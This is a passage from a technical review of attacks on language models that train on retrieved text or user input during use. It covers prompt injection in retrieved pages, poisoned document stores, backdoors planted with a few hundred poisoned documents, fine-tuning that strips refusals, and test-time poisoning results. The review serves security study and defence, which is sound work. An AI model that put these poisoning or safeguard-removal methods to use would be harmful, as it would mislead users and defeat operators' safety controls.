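When the page is in the prompt, the model may mistake that line for part of the user's request. Chen and colleagues describe a common defence. The software puts the request and the retrieved page in separate messages with different roles, and stops text in the page from closing its own message and opening a trusted one. Developers then train the model to follow instructions only from the trusted role. The defence assumes that the system already knows which text to trust.

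Hardt and Sun's method trains on the page without assigning it a role, and the page isn't in the prompt when the model answers, so the model can't treat it as untrusted. Some other defences that Chen and colleagues list would still work because they don't rely on a label in the prompt. A filter can remove suspected commands before training, and limits on an agent's actions apply regardless of what has influenced its weights.

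An operator could also label the page during training by placing a role marker before it and training only on the words that follow the marker. Feng and colleagues' service similarly presents each message in the user's role and leaves the role markers out of the loss. Training on these messages still changed the model's answers, even when the researchers removed the earlier conversation from the prompt. A role marker alone therefore doesn't stop training on one role's text from affecting the assistant's replies. But the user's role is normally trusted, so a marker for untrusted data might work better if developers had trained the model to respect it.

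Making a command more probable doesn't necessarily make a model obey it. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether models can act on descriptions they have seen only in training. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion weights) on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. They asked the model to reply to an ordinary question as Pangolin would. The prompt didn't mention German, and the training data contained no examples of Pangolin's replies.

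The model failed when the training data only repeated the same descriptions, but it could act on them when the data contained 300 paraphrases of each. Larger models did better. The models also had some success on a harder version in which the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so they had to combine two facts from different training documents to answer in German.

On this evidence, one training step on a planted command in a single wording would probably not make a model obey it. Fifty copies of the same page might not help an attacker much either, but many differently worded pages could. Current models may need fewer wordings than GPT-3, which dates from 2020. But Berglund and colleagues told the model whose behaviour to imitate, while a planted command would have to change how the model behaves as itself.

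Berglund and colleagues also found that when descriptions came from two sources, models learned to favour the more reliable one. This suggests that information about a text's source can have some effect during training. But they tested only whether the models recalled the descriptions, which is easier than acting on them.

A planted example doesn't depend on this ability. If a page contains the programmer's question followed by a wrong answer, training on the page directly raises the probability of that answer. A filter that looks for commands might also miss such a page, because it has none.

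### Adapters made by imitation

Networks that turn documents into adapters may pass on commands more readily than ordinary next-token training does. Charakorn and colleagues, like Zhong and colleagues, train theirs so that a model with only the adapter answers like the same model with the document in its prompt. For Doc-to-LoRA, training minimises

KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p_adapter(y | x) )

where c is the document, x is the question and y is a possible reply. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and equals zero when they match.

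If the document contains an injected command, the loss is lowest when the version with the adapter responds the same way as the version that reads the document, whether that means obeying the command or ignoring it. A well-trained network should therefore reproduce the model's response, even when the model obeys by mistake. This is an inference from the training objective, because the papers on these networks don't test injected commands. Charakorn and colleagues trained mainly on educational web pages and questions about their content, which may include too few commands for the network to learn this behaviour.

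One of their experiments does suggest that an adapter can carry a request. They put the question in the adapter and the passage in the prompt, the reverse of what the network had learned to do. The replies contained 59% of the words in the correct answers, compared with 74% in the normal arrangement and 19% with no passage. The 59% figure probably overstates how often the model answered the question, because the replies were long and a reply that only restated the passage would also contain the right words.

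The imitation objective seems to have helped. Of two half-trained networks, the one trained by imitation scored 39% on this reversed test and the one trained on next-token prediction scored 24%. Charakorn and colleagues also name safety and alignment prompts as good candidates for conversion into adapters, which would make sense only if adapters can carry instructions.

*LatentSkill* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It converts written procedures for agents into adapters and tests them on the household tasks in ALFWorld. Qwen3-8B completed 74.3% of one set of tasks with the adapters, 52.9% with the same procedures in its prompt, and 43.6% with neither. The result shows that an agent can follow directions from an adapter, but not that it would follow an unfamiliar command hidden in a document, because the network that generates the adapters was trained partly on a stronger model's recorded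 attempts at such tasks. *vSFT* (2026) uses a similar network to turn a supervisor's verbal feedback into weight changes during use, so anyone who could pass off their own text as feedback might be able to direct the agent.

*LatentSkill* argues that keeping procedures out of the prompt improves security because the prompt also carries untrusted text. This separation helps as long as only trusted procedures reach the weights. If the operator also converts untrusted documents into weights, commands in those documents could arrive through the same channel as the trusted procedures, and a reviewer couldn't read them in the weights.

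A designer might reduce this risk by adapting an idea from Chen and colleagues, who train a model to respond to a document with an injected command as the original model would respond to the clean version. For an adapter network, the designer could convert the altered document into an adapter but give the clean document to the version of the model that reads the text. The loss would then be lowest when the adapter left the command out, though this is also an untested inference.

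### Training order and long texts

Two of Hardt and Sun's design choices might give planted text extra influence. Their experiments contained no attacker, so both points are inferences.

The system trains on the nearest text first, and someone who plants a page will try to make it the nearest. The order can matter because Adam sets each step by dividing a running average of a weight's recent gradients by their typical size. The first step has no history, so the weight moves by the full learning rate. If the second text produces an equal and opposite gradient, the average nearly cancels, and with Adam's usual settings the weight moves back by only 5% of the first step.

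Suppose a planted page pulls one weight up and nineteen other texts each pull it down equally hard. Compared with twenty texts that all pull down, the planted page raises the weight's final position by 5.8 times the learning rate if it comes first, and by 0.2 times if it comes last. In both cases the other texts outweigh it, and the weight ends up well below its starting point. Going first helps the page only if the system carries Adam's running averages over from one text to the next. If the system resets them for each text, every text gets a full-sized step.

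The earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether the order of the texts matters in practice. Feng and colleagues put the text closest to the harmful request last in their attack sequences, and reversing the sequences made the attack less successful. Reversal also weakened the attack when the weights were fixed, because it changed the conversation, so the test can't isolate the effect of order on training.

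Hardt and Sun's system splits a long text into chunks and takes one training step on each. If 49 neighbours fit into one chunk each and another fills 50 chunks, that one text supplies just over half of the training steps, although the search compared only its opening with the request. If the text also ranks first, the system takes all 50 steps before it trains on any other text.

A long input won't necessarily have much influence, because chunks whose gradients don't align with the answer's might mostly add noise. When Feng and colleagues sent the final harmful request at every turn, training on the repeated message made little difference for three of their four models. This result is only weakly reassuring, because the repetition also changed the conversation, and the chunks of a long document can differ from one another.

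An operator could limit how many training steps any one source contributes. The limit would have to cover all the pages from that source, since otherwise someone could evade it by splitting a long text across several pages. It would also reduce what the model could learn from useful long texts, such as the library's own manual.

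## Evidence from other systems: poisoned document stores, fine-tuning and image models

Researchers have studied parts of this process for longer in other systems. Attacks on document stores show how easily planted text reaches a model that reads it without training on it. Fine-tuning experiments show what training on bad text can do, though they often use many more steps than a single request allows. Some image classifiers adapt while in use, but partly through a mechanism that language models don't normally have.

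### Planted text and models that only read it

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, tested an attacker who picks a question and a wrong answer, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and adds a few texts to a document store. The attacker can't see the store's contents or query the language model. In the harder version, the attacker also can't access the retriever, the embedding model that finds passages for the prompt. With five planted texts per question in a store of 2,681,468, the model gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, compared with less than 70% for each of five earlier attacks.

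The planted texts made up only about 0.0002% of the store for each question, but their effect depends on their share of the few passages in the prompt, and five texts can fill a five-passage prompt. Zou and colleagues also cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, far more than they would need.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that an attacker may not be able to outnumber the honest texts, so they allowed only one planted text per question, in a prompt of five passages. Their attack, CorruptRAG, produced the attacker's chosen answer 84% to 98% of the time across four GPT models and three sets of questions. Under the same limit, PoisonedRAG succeeded 48% to 83% of the time. CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer, which is easy to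 find for most factual questions.

A single text can do this partly because the search often returns few other relevant passages. When Zhang and colleagues checked 50 questions without any attack, most had fewer than three relevant passages among the five returned. The attack also worked about as well when the prompt held 30 passages.

A poisoned text can get into the prompt without changing the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues also tested an older attack that optimises a text only to match the question. Its texts reached the top five for at least 99% of questions, but the model gave the attacker's chosen answer in only 1% to 10% of cases. Measuring only retrieval can therefore greatly overstate how often a fixed model's answer would change.

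Attack success rates can also count responses that include the correct answer. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, repeated PoisonedRAG with GPT-4o on Natural Questions and found the attacker's answer in 88% of responses and the correct answer in 33%. These total more than 100%, so at least 21% of responses must have contained both. Readers of those responses are better off than readers who see only the wrong answer.

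Nie and colleagues mainly tested whether the attacks still work in a more realistic system. Many systems split documents into short chunks before embedding them, then use a reranker, a second model that compares each candidate with the question and picks the best. With these steps added, the success rates of three earlier attacks fell from 84–96% to 12–37%. PoisonedRAG barely affected one of the larger models, Qwen3-Max, which answered 58% of the Natural Questions correctly with or without it.

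The earlier attacks failed because splitting a document also splits the text that made it match the question. At the smallest chunk size, the best chunk kept only about a third of the whole document's similarity to the question. But an attack redesigned to account for chunking and reranking succeeded 89% to 96% of the time, though in its main version the attacker also had open models similar to the victim's. Chunking and reranking therefore stopped attacks that weren't designed to get past them, so they offer less protection than the first result suggests.

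### Knowing the question or knowing the retriever

An attacker rarely knows exactly what a user will ask. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the question the attacker knew. They measured only what the search returned, using two small stores of scientific and medical texts (5,183 and 3,633 documents).

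When the attacker knew the full question, one planted document reached the top ten for 100% of the questions in the first store and 89% in the second. Planting five documents per question also pushed out legitimate ones. In the first store, the share of questions with a relevant document in the top ten fell from 66% to 55%.

Attackers often needed to know only part of a question. For longer questions, which averaged about eleven significant words, an attacker who knew two of those words, chosen at random, got a planted document into the top ten 40% of the time. An attacker who knew four succeeded 90% of the time. Both results use five planted documents per question. Someone who wanted to mislead users of the tide-gauge library could probably guess that their questions would contain the library's name and words such as "damaged" and "skip".

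Many of the questions in the second store were so short that two words revealed the whole question. Sung and colleagues therefore rely on the longer questions for this comparison.

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, gave the attacker the opposite kind of knowledge. Their attacker has full access to the retriever's weights but has to plan for questions they have never seen. They added 10 or 50 planted documents to stores containing millions and counted how often at least one reached the top 20. The results for 50 documents include these:

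| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last three retrievers are built from large language models, and most such retrievers resisted the attack much better than Contriever, an older retriever. Contriever ranks texts by the inner product of two embeddings, so a document can score highly just because its embedding has a large magnitude. A system that ranks texts by their distance from the request doesn't have this weakness. Larger retrievers also seem to be more resistant. On HotpotQA, the attack's success rate fell from 25% for the smallest Qwen3 retriever to 11% for the largest.

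When the attacker prepared documents for one retriever and used them against another, the success rate was below 1% for every pair. These documents were strings of fragments tuned to one retriever. PoisonedRAG's attacker, who succeeded without access to the retriever, knew the question and wrote readable text about it. Knowing roughly what people will ask therefore seems to matter more than knowing how the retriever works. An operator can keep the retriever private, but can't do much to hide the sort of questions people ask about a product.

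### What happens when the system trains on the planted text

A system that trains on the nearest neighbours of each request can use the same kind of search, so the retrieval results apply to it fairly well. But Hardt and Sun's store held 210 million texts, about 80 times as many as PoisonedRAG's. A larger store may contain more genuine pages that outrank the planted one, especially on popular subjects.

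The success rates for answers don't carry over to next-token training. A fixed model reads the passages together, and when they conflict, its answer depends on which one it favors. CorruptRAG exploits this by wording a passage so that the model favors it over the others. Next-token training doesn't compare passages in this way, so a persuasive passage may have no more influence than a plain statement of the same false claim.

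Using fifty neighbours also dilutes the planted texts. Five planted texts would fill a five-passage prompt but make up only a tenth of fifty single-step neighbours. How much this helps depends on what the other 45 contain. Suppose three of them give the correct answer to the exact question and the rest only mention the subject. If the eight passages that answer the question have equal effects and the rest have none, the probability of the wrong answer would move towards five eighths, the planted texts' share of those eight. With one planted text instead of five, it would move towards a quarter.

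When a subject is obscure, the store has fewer genuine pages to offset the planted ones. If it has only one genuine page about skipping damaged records, a single planted page makes up half of its pages on that subject.

Text that is harmless to a model that only reads it could also harm a model that trains on it. The texts that the older attack optimised only for retrieval had little effect on a fixed model's answers. But a training step on very surprising text can change the weights a lot, whether or not the text makes sense. The step might not push the model towards an answer the attacker chose, but it could make all its answers worse. None of these studies tested this, because none of their models trained on what the search returned.

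An operator who trains on neighbours can use chunking and reranking, but Hardt and Sun's system has no reranker. It also embeds only the opening of a long text, so the loss of similarity that Nie and colleagues measured wouldn't occur during the search. The operator could also apply filters designed for poisoned retrieval before training, and the evidence on those belongs with the other defences.

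### Fine-tuning on harmful and harmless examples

Fine-tuning, like per-request adaptation, changes the model's weights. The best-known experiment is by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public interface, for less than $0.20. Afterwards, the model complied with nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets also weakened its refusals, but to a lesser extent.

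He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What Is in Your Safe Data?*, investigated why fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. They looked for harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in either the model's internal representations or the gradients they produced. After fine-tuning on 100 such examples, the model complied with more than 70% of the harmful requests in their test, compared with fewer than 20% after fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions.

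This fits the first-order formula, in which a text's subject matters only through its effect on the text's gradients. Someone checking for harmful content would have no reason to remove a list of cooking tips.

These results involve very different numbers of training steps. Alpaca, one of the harmless datasets that Qi and colleagues used, has about 52,000 examples. One pass over it in batches of 32 takes about 1,600 steps, while Hardt and Sun's system usually takes a few dozen. Adam moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. At Hardt and Sun's rate of 0.00002, fifty steps can move a weight by about 0.001, and 1,600 steps by about 0.03. A weakening that builds up over a whole dataset may be too small to notice after one request.

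Training for only a few steps doesn't protect a model against examples chosen to do harm. Qi and colleagues made five passes over their ten examples, so the model processed 50 examples, the same as the number of neighbours in Hardt and Sun's full setting. A user who can supply training examples is in much the same position as the attacker in that experiment, but an outsider isn't, because their text has to compete with other people's.

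He and colleagues' result raises the possibility that training on the nearest neighbours of a harmful request could weaken the model's refusal, even if every neighbour is harmless. A nearest-neighbour search looks for texts that resemble the request, and He and colleagues selected their damaging examples in a loosely similar way, though the search uses a separate embedding model. Both fine-tuning studies also trained on requests paired with replies. A manual or a web page usually has no such pairs, so training on it might affect refusals less.

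These findings may also depend on the model. Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning security repeated several attacks under the same conditions and found that success didn't rise or fall steadily with model size. Backdoors that transfer between languages worked almost perfectly on larger models in earlier studies but failed completely on the survey's models, which had 1 to 4 billion weights. An attack that fails on a small research model could therefore work on a large commercial one.

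### A nearly constant number of poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested. Earlier work had often assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens, so the largest models had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when its input contained a particular phrase. They saw the same pattern in smaller fine-tuning experiments.

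Per-request adaptation shouldn't rely on the size of the store for protection. A planted page can be a tiny share of the data and still have its full effect if the model trains on it. But the threshold of 250 doesn't apply to a single request, which typically uses no more than fifty neighbours. That threshold comes from teaching a model to link an unfamiliar phrase with strange behaviour. Changing which of two already plausible answers the model gives could take far less training.

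The count may matter more if the changes persist. If a shared adapter keeps what it learns and the search returns a planted page once a day, the adapter will have trained on that page 250 times after about eight months. But repeats of one document may teach a model much less than varied wordings, as in the experiments with invented chatbots.

### Adapter rank and resistance to bad data

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared training a LoRA adapter with training all of a model's weights in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* They conclude that LoRA resists backdoors better but suffers more from untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker only wants to make the model worse.

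Their theory starts from the inner product of the gradients that two inputs produce, the same kind of quantity that determines how one passage affects an answer. Let h(x) be the list of n numbers that enters a layer for input x. For that layer, the two methods contribute

full fine-tuning: h(x)ᵀ h(x′)

LoRA: h(x)ᵀ AᵀA h(x′)

where A is the thin matrix that first compresses the layer's input to r numbers. If two inputs differ only in ways that A discards, the adapter can't tell them apart at this layer when training starts.

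Standard software gives the entries of A random starting values with a variance of 1/(3n). When both inputs are the same, the LoRA term is on average r/(3n) times the term for full fine-tuning, or about 0.13% of it when r is 16 and n is 4,096. A higher learning rate can make up for the smaller size, but not for the information that A discards. Liang and colleagues prove that LoRA matches full fine-tuning only if r equals n and the variance is 1/n. They conclude that rank and starting variance largely determine how an adapter responds to bad data.

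A backdoored model must behave normally unless one small feature is present, and a narrow adapter may not represent that feature well. This simplicity is a weakness when errors are spread throughout the data, because the adapter has less capacity to fit them without affecting everything else. Liang and colleagues' experiments with different shares of poisoned data agreed with the theory. The proofs assume an infinitely wide network and compare the two methods one layer at a time.

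The assumption of an infinitely wide network may suit per-request adaptation better than ordinary fine-tuning. It implies that the inner products stay constant throughout training, which is closer to the truth after ten small steps than after thousands. However, neither type of attack closely matches a planted page. A backdoor has no effect until a trigger appears, but an adapter that lasts for one answer won't be there to respond to a later trigger. Untargeted poisoning is meant to cause general damage, while someone who recommends "skip_bad" wants one particular wrong answer. An operator therefore can't tell from this study whether a rank of 4 or 64 would be safer.

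### Image classifiers that adapt during use

Researchers have attacked image classifiers during adaptation. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) studied systems that adapt to a batch of 200 images and then classify every image in it. An attacker who submits a few of the images can affect how the system classifies the others, even though those images are unaltered.

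The attack aimed to make the system give one chosen image a chosen wrong label. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, ten planted images succeeded in at least 92.8% of trials for all six adaptation methods in the study. Five planted images succeeded in 58% to 81% of trials. The attack needed more images on CIFAR-10-C, a set of smaller pictures in ten categories, where it succeeded in 83% to 93% of trials when 40 of 200 images were planted.

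The attack worked mainly through batch normalisation, which many image models use to keep their internal values in a standard range. For each feature, the system subtracts the batch average and divides by the batch standard deviation. Suppose a feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across 190 ordinary images, and a value of 20 in each of ten planted images. The average for the whole batch rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 4.5. An ordinary image with a value of 2 is then normalised to about 0.2 instead of 2, so a feature that stood out almost disappears.

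That calculation involves no training step, so the main experiments by Wu and colleagues provide little evidence about how planted data acts through gradients. They found that the attack was slightly less successful against methods that also took training steps, with its success rate falling by less than 7 percentage points for ten images on ImageNet-C.

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong et al., 2023) also found that classifiers that adapt at test time are vulnerable. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li et al., 2024) then argued that both studies gave the attacker unrealistic advantages.

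| Study | Sees the current weights | Sees other users' images | When the planted images arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | During adaptation |
| Cong and colleagues | No | No | All before adaptation starts |
| Su and colleagues | No | No | During adaptation, among other users' images |

Su and colleagues modified the two earlier attacks to follow their stricter rules and added two of their own. The table below shows some of the CIFAR-10-C results as error rates on other users' images. The last column is for the more damaging of the two new attacks. Without adaptation, the error rate was 43.8%.

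| Adaptation method | No attack | Wu's attack, modified | Cong's attack, modified | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% |

The modified attacks did so little damage that adapting was still far better than not adapting. Su and colleagues conclude that these methods are more robust than people had believed. But their own attack made TENT, a simple and widely used method, perform much worse than a model that never adapts. The performance of the more elaborate methods, CoTTA and ROID, hardly changed under any of the attacks.

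### Why the image studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from different measurements. Wu and colleagues' figure of 92.8% is the share of trials in which one chosen image got one chosen label, whereas Su and colleagues report the error rate over everyone's images. When Wu and colleagues tried to cause errors in general, 20 planted images in a batch raised TENT's error rate on ImageNet-C from 45% to 75%. In Su and colleagues' version of the attack, it rose only from 63% to 67%. Su and colleagues used more heavily damaged images, which explains the higher starting point, but the two increases still differ greatly.

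An attacker who can follow a model's changes through its answers loses little by not seeing its current weights. Su and colleagues trained a copy of the model using the service's answers to the attacker's own queries. For one of their attacks, planted images designed with the copy produced an average error of 42% across three methods on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 45% for images designed with the model's current weights and 28% for images designed with only its original weights.

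Access to the other users' images probably matters more. Su and colleagues argue that an attacker who can see the victims' images may tailor the planted images to that particular batch, without corrupting the adaptation more generally. Without that access, the attacker has to cause damage that carries over to unseen images.

### From images to retrieved text

Most language models have no equivalent of the shared batch statistics. They normalise each token's values separately, so one user's text doesn't alter the scale of another's. Wu and colleagues excluded methods that adapt to a single image because those methods make independent predictions and so avoid the risk the paper describes. Per-request adaptation with a reset is similar, as long as the system keeps requests apart. If an operator trained one adapter on several users' requests at once to save computing, one user's text could again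 affect another's results through the gradients.

The assumptions that Su and colleagues reject can be quite realistic for a document store. A planted web page normally sits in the store long before anyone asks the relevant question, so an attacker can submit all the poisoned data before adaptation begins, which they consider impractical. They also doubt that an attacker could know the weights of a model that keeps changing, but reset adaptation starts from the same weights every time, and anyone can download those weights if the operator uses a public model. The attacker still can't see the user's request or the other neighbours, though Sung and colleagues' results suggest that a rough guess at the request is often enough to get a page retrieved.

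Persistent adaptation is more like the image experiments, where each batch starts from weights that earlier batches have changed. It can also increase errors without an attacker. On CIFAR-100-C, a 100-category version of the test, TENT had an error rate of 60% with no planted images, compared with 46% for the model that never adapted.

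## Attack experiments on language models that adapt during use

Three studies from 2026 test attacks on language models that train while people use them. Each measures how often a model fulfils harmful requests that it would normally refuse, and evaluates a defence. In all three, the attacker writes the text or questions that the model learns from, so the results apply mainly to operators who train models on what users send.

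| Study | What the model trains on | How long the change lasts | Training steps | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonelli and colleagues | The request, or text the user supplies | One answer | Up to 10 | 1.5 to 120 billion |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's earlier messages | One chat | Up to 11 | About 4 to 8 billion |
| Khattar and colleagues | Its own answers to a mixed set of questions | The whole run | 250 to 350 | 0.5 to 8 billion |

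### Training for a single answer

Antonelli and colleagues used 50 harmful requests and seven open models. For each request they adapted the model, sampled ten answers and restored the original weights. Another model, Llama3 70B, judged whether each answer fulfilled the request. These are the average results with LoRA adapters:

| Adaptation data | Share of all answers | Requests fulfilled in at least one of ten tries |
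|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4% |
| The request itself | 8% | 17% |
| Harmful examples from the user | 75% | 95% |
| The start of a cooperative reply to the request | 74% | 93% |

The last row represents systems that learn from a reply while still working on the request, if an attacker can influence that reply.

The 17% figure is somewhat generous because the average uses whichever amount of training produced the highest rate for each model. If all seven models trained for the same number of steps, the average would be at most 13%, and with the longest training it would be 6%. Some of the 17% may also be due to chance, because each rate is the highest of four results and one request out of 50 changes a model's rate by two points. The result for harmful examples is still 95% when every model gets the same amount of training.

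Models also differed a lot when they trained only on the request. The rate rose from 2% to 38% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 2% to 22% for Llama3 8B, but Gemma 7B never exceeded its original 10%. More training often reduced the effect, and the rate for Qwen2.5 7B fell to 4% after five steps.

The two largest of these models were much more resistant. Llama3 70B's rate rose from 4% to 8%, or two more requests, and Qwen3 32B's stayed at 2%. But Antonelli and colleagues adapted the training settings from smaller models instead of tuning them for the large ones, so better settings might have had more effect. The resistance also depended on the requests. On a second set of 48 requests, about weapons and illegal drugs, training on the request alone raised Qwen3 32B's rate from 10% to 25%, while Llama3 70B's stayed at 2%.

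Model size gave much less protection against harmful examples. Llama3 70B fulfilled 94% of the requests in at least one of ten tries, and Qwen3 32B fulfilled 78%. The models differ more when every answer is counted separately, with 33% of Qwen3 32B's answers harmful, compared with 93% of Qwen3 8B's.

A control experiment put the same examples in the prompt without changing the weights. Five of the seven models then refused every request, and the average attack success rate in ten tries was 11%, so the examples worked mainly through training. A fixed model can still be vulnerable to more effective prompts. An existing prompt-only attack on Llama3 8B succeeded on 68% of the requests without training and nearly 100% with it.

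With a single example, Llama3 8B and Qwen3 8B reached almost the same attack success rates as with the full set, but the rate for Gemma 7B with an adapter was only 56% instead of 94%. When the examples covered one type of harm, such as violence, the models usually began helping with other types too, with success above 85% in ten tries for almost every combination.

These numbers are a concern for operators who let users supply training examples. They are harder to apply to a planted web page, because nobody has tested how many ordinary neighbours it would take to cancel the effect of one harmful example.

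Antonelli and colleagues also tested 100 harmless requests on similar subjects, to see whether the attack made models less useful. With an adapter, Qwen3 8B's refusal rate fell from 13% to 1%, but Llama3 8B's rose from 30% to 58%, which contradicts their description of a consistent fall in refusals. After the same amount of training, 62% of Llama3 8B's answers to harmful requests from the same benchmark were harmful. It would be odd for a model to become more willing to help with harmful requests and less willing to help with harmless ones. The judge may have counted some broken answers as refusals.

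### Results on a fine-tuning service

Antonelli and colleagues used Tinker, a commercial service for fine-tuning models with LoRA adapters, because no company then offered a dedicated service for test-time training. They tested Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, with the same settings they had used on their own machines.

When trained only on the request, neither model fulfilled any of the requests. Very short training on harmful examples also failed. With longer training, GPT-OSS 120B fulfilled 86% of the requests in at least one of ten tries, and with the longest training it fulfilled all of them. The attack cost less than two dollars.

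Qwen3 8B behaved differently. Harmful examples raised its rate to 56%, but the longest training lowered it to 2%. The same model had reached 100% on the researchers' own machines. Training on the start of a cooperative reply worked in both cases. The settings therefore didn't transfer perfectly, and tuning them for the service might give better results.

The experiment confirms that a model with 120 billion weights can lose its safeguards after a few training steps on a commercial system. It adds less evidence about the danger of per-request adaptation, because Tinker's customers choose their own training data and the earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment had already shown that a few harmful examples can undo a commercial model's safety training. An operator who trains on users' examples would give ordinary users similar power over the model, perhaps without realising it.

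### Broken answers that look harmful

Training on a few short texts can also damage a model's ability to write. Some models in these experiments repeated one sentence over and over, produced gibberish, or wrote a list of steps with the content left blank. Many of these answers opened with a cooperative phrase, so the automatic judge misclassified them as harmful.

Antonelli and colleagues tested the judge on 300 answers that people had already labelled, and it classified 91% of them correctly. They then added 50 broken answers from their own experiments. The judge wrongly classified all 50 as harmful, which lowered its accuracy to 78%.

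The paper describes this as overestimating attack success by up to 13 percentage points. But the fall in accuracy depends on how many broken answers the researchers chose to add. With 100 instead of 50, all misjudged in the same way, accuracy would have fallen to 68%. The test proves that the judge can be fooled, but it doesn't measure how much the attack results would have been inflated without a correction.

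Simple rules, such as looking for repetition, caught 45 of the 50 broken answers. A second language model, asked only whether an answer was properly formed, caught all 50. Its first version also rejected some real answers because the benchmark had cut them off mid-sentence. After the researchers told it about the cuts, its accuracy on the combined set was 92%. All the success rates above count an answer only if it passed this kind of check and the safety judge also classified it as harmful.

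The safety judge still wrongly flagged 21 of the 300 original answers and missed six harmful ones. Neither judge tests whether harmful instructions would work, so a fluent answer full of mistakes can count as a successful attack. This matters more for adapted models than for ordinary ones, because the training may damage a model's knowledge as well as its tendency to refuse.

### Training on a user's messages

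Feng and colleagues studied a chat service that trains an adapter on each message and keeps the adapter until the chat ends. Their attacker sends twelve messages that lead up to a harmful request. The service trains on the first eleven, but the model answers the twelfth before the service trains on it.

Leading a model towards a harmful request over several messages can work even if its weights never change, so Feng and colleagues sent identical messages to the same model with and without updates. They tested 100 harmful requests on four models. A language model scored the final answers from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as success. The researchers measured success with one try, in which the model always chose its most probable next token, and with ten tries, for which they sampled only the final answer again and kept the rest of the chat.

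| Model | One try, no updates | One try, updates | Ten tries, no updates | Ten tries, updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |
| Average | 34% | 47% | 44% | 66% |

Updates raised the attack success rate by 13 percentage points with one try and by 22 with ten. With 100 requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so the exact increase for any one model is uncertain. The evidence that updates raise the rate is stronger, because it rose for every model on both measures.

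The messages contribute more to the attack's success than the training updates do. Without any updates, the attack succeeded in one try 34% of the time, and the updates raised that to 47%. They made the biggest relative difference against the two models that had best resisted the messages, more than doubling the attack's success rate in ten tries on each.

To find out whether any training would have this effect, Feng and colleagues kept the attacker's messages in the chat but trained the adapter on different text. These are the success rates in ten tries:

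| Text used for training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 69% | 20% | 19% |
| The attacker's messages | 85% | 85% | 51% | 43% |
| Harmless text, same subject | 64% | 66% | 30% | 14% |
| Harmful text, different subject | 72% | 74% | 26% | 21% |
| Harmless text, different subject | 67% | 58% | 21% | 28% |

Training on harmless text left the average almost unchanged, whatever the subject. Training on harmful text about another subject raised it by only four or five points. The training text had its full effect only when it was both harmful and close to the final request, which fits the first-order formula.

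This result also differs from the finding that harmful examples about one subject weaken refusals on others. The training texts may explain the difference. The examples in the single-answer experiments included the start of a cooperative reply, which could teach a model to cooperate in general. The chat service trained only on the user's messages, which contain no replies to imitate.

### Separating the adapter from the conversation

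Updates can affect the final answer by changing the weights that produce it and by changing the model's earlier replies, which are still in the chat when the harmful request arrives. A model that has already given a few partly harmful replies may be more likely to comply.

Feng and colleagues separated these effects for Qwen3-8B by combining each chat history with each set of weights. The cells give success in one try and in ten:

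| Chat history | Original weights | Adapted weights |
|---|---|---|
| From the chat without updates | 59% / 67% | 66% / 71% |
| From the chat with updates | 60% / 80% | 73% / 85% |
| None | 1% / 5% | 8% / 35% |

With ten tries, changing only the weights added 4 points, changing only the history added 13, and changing both added 18. Most of the ten-try gain therefore came from the earlier replies in the history, which the updates had altered. With one try, the weights mattered more, adding 7 points alone compared with 1 for the history alone.

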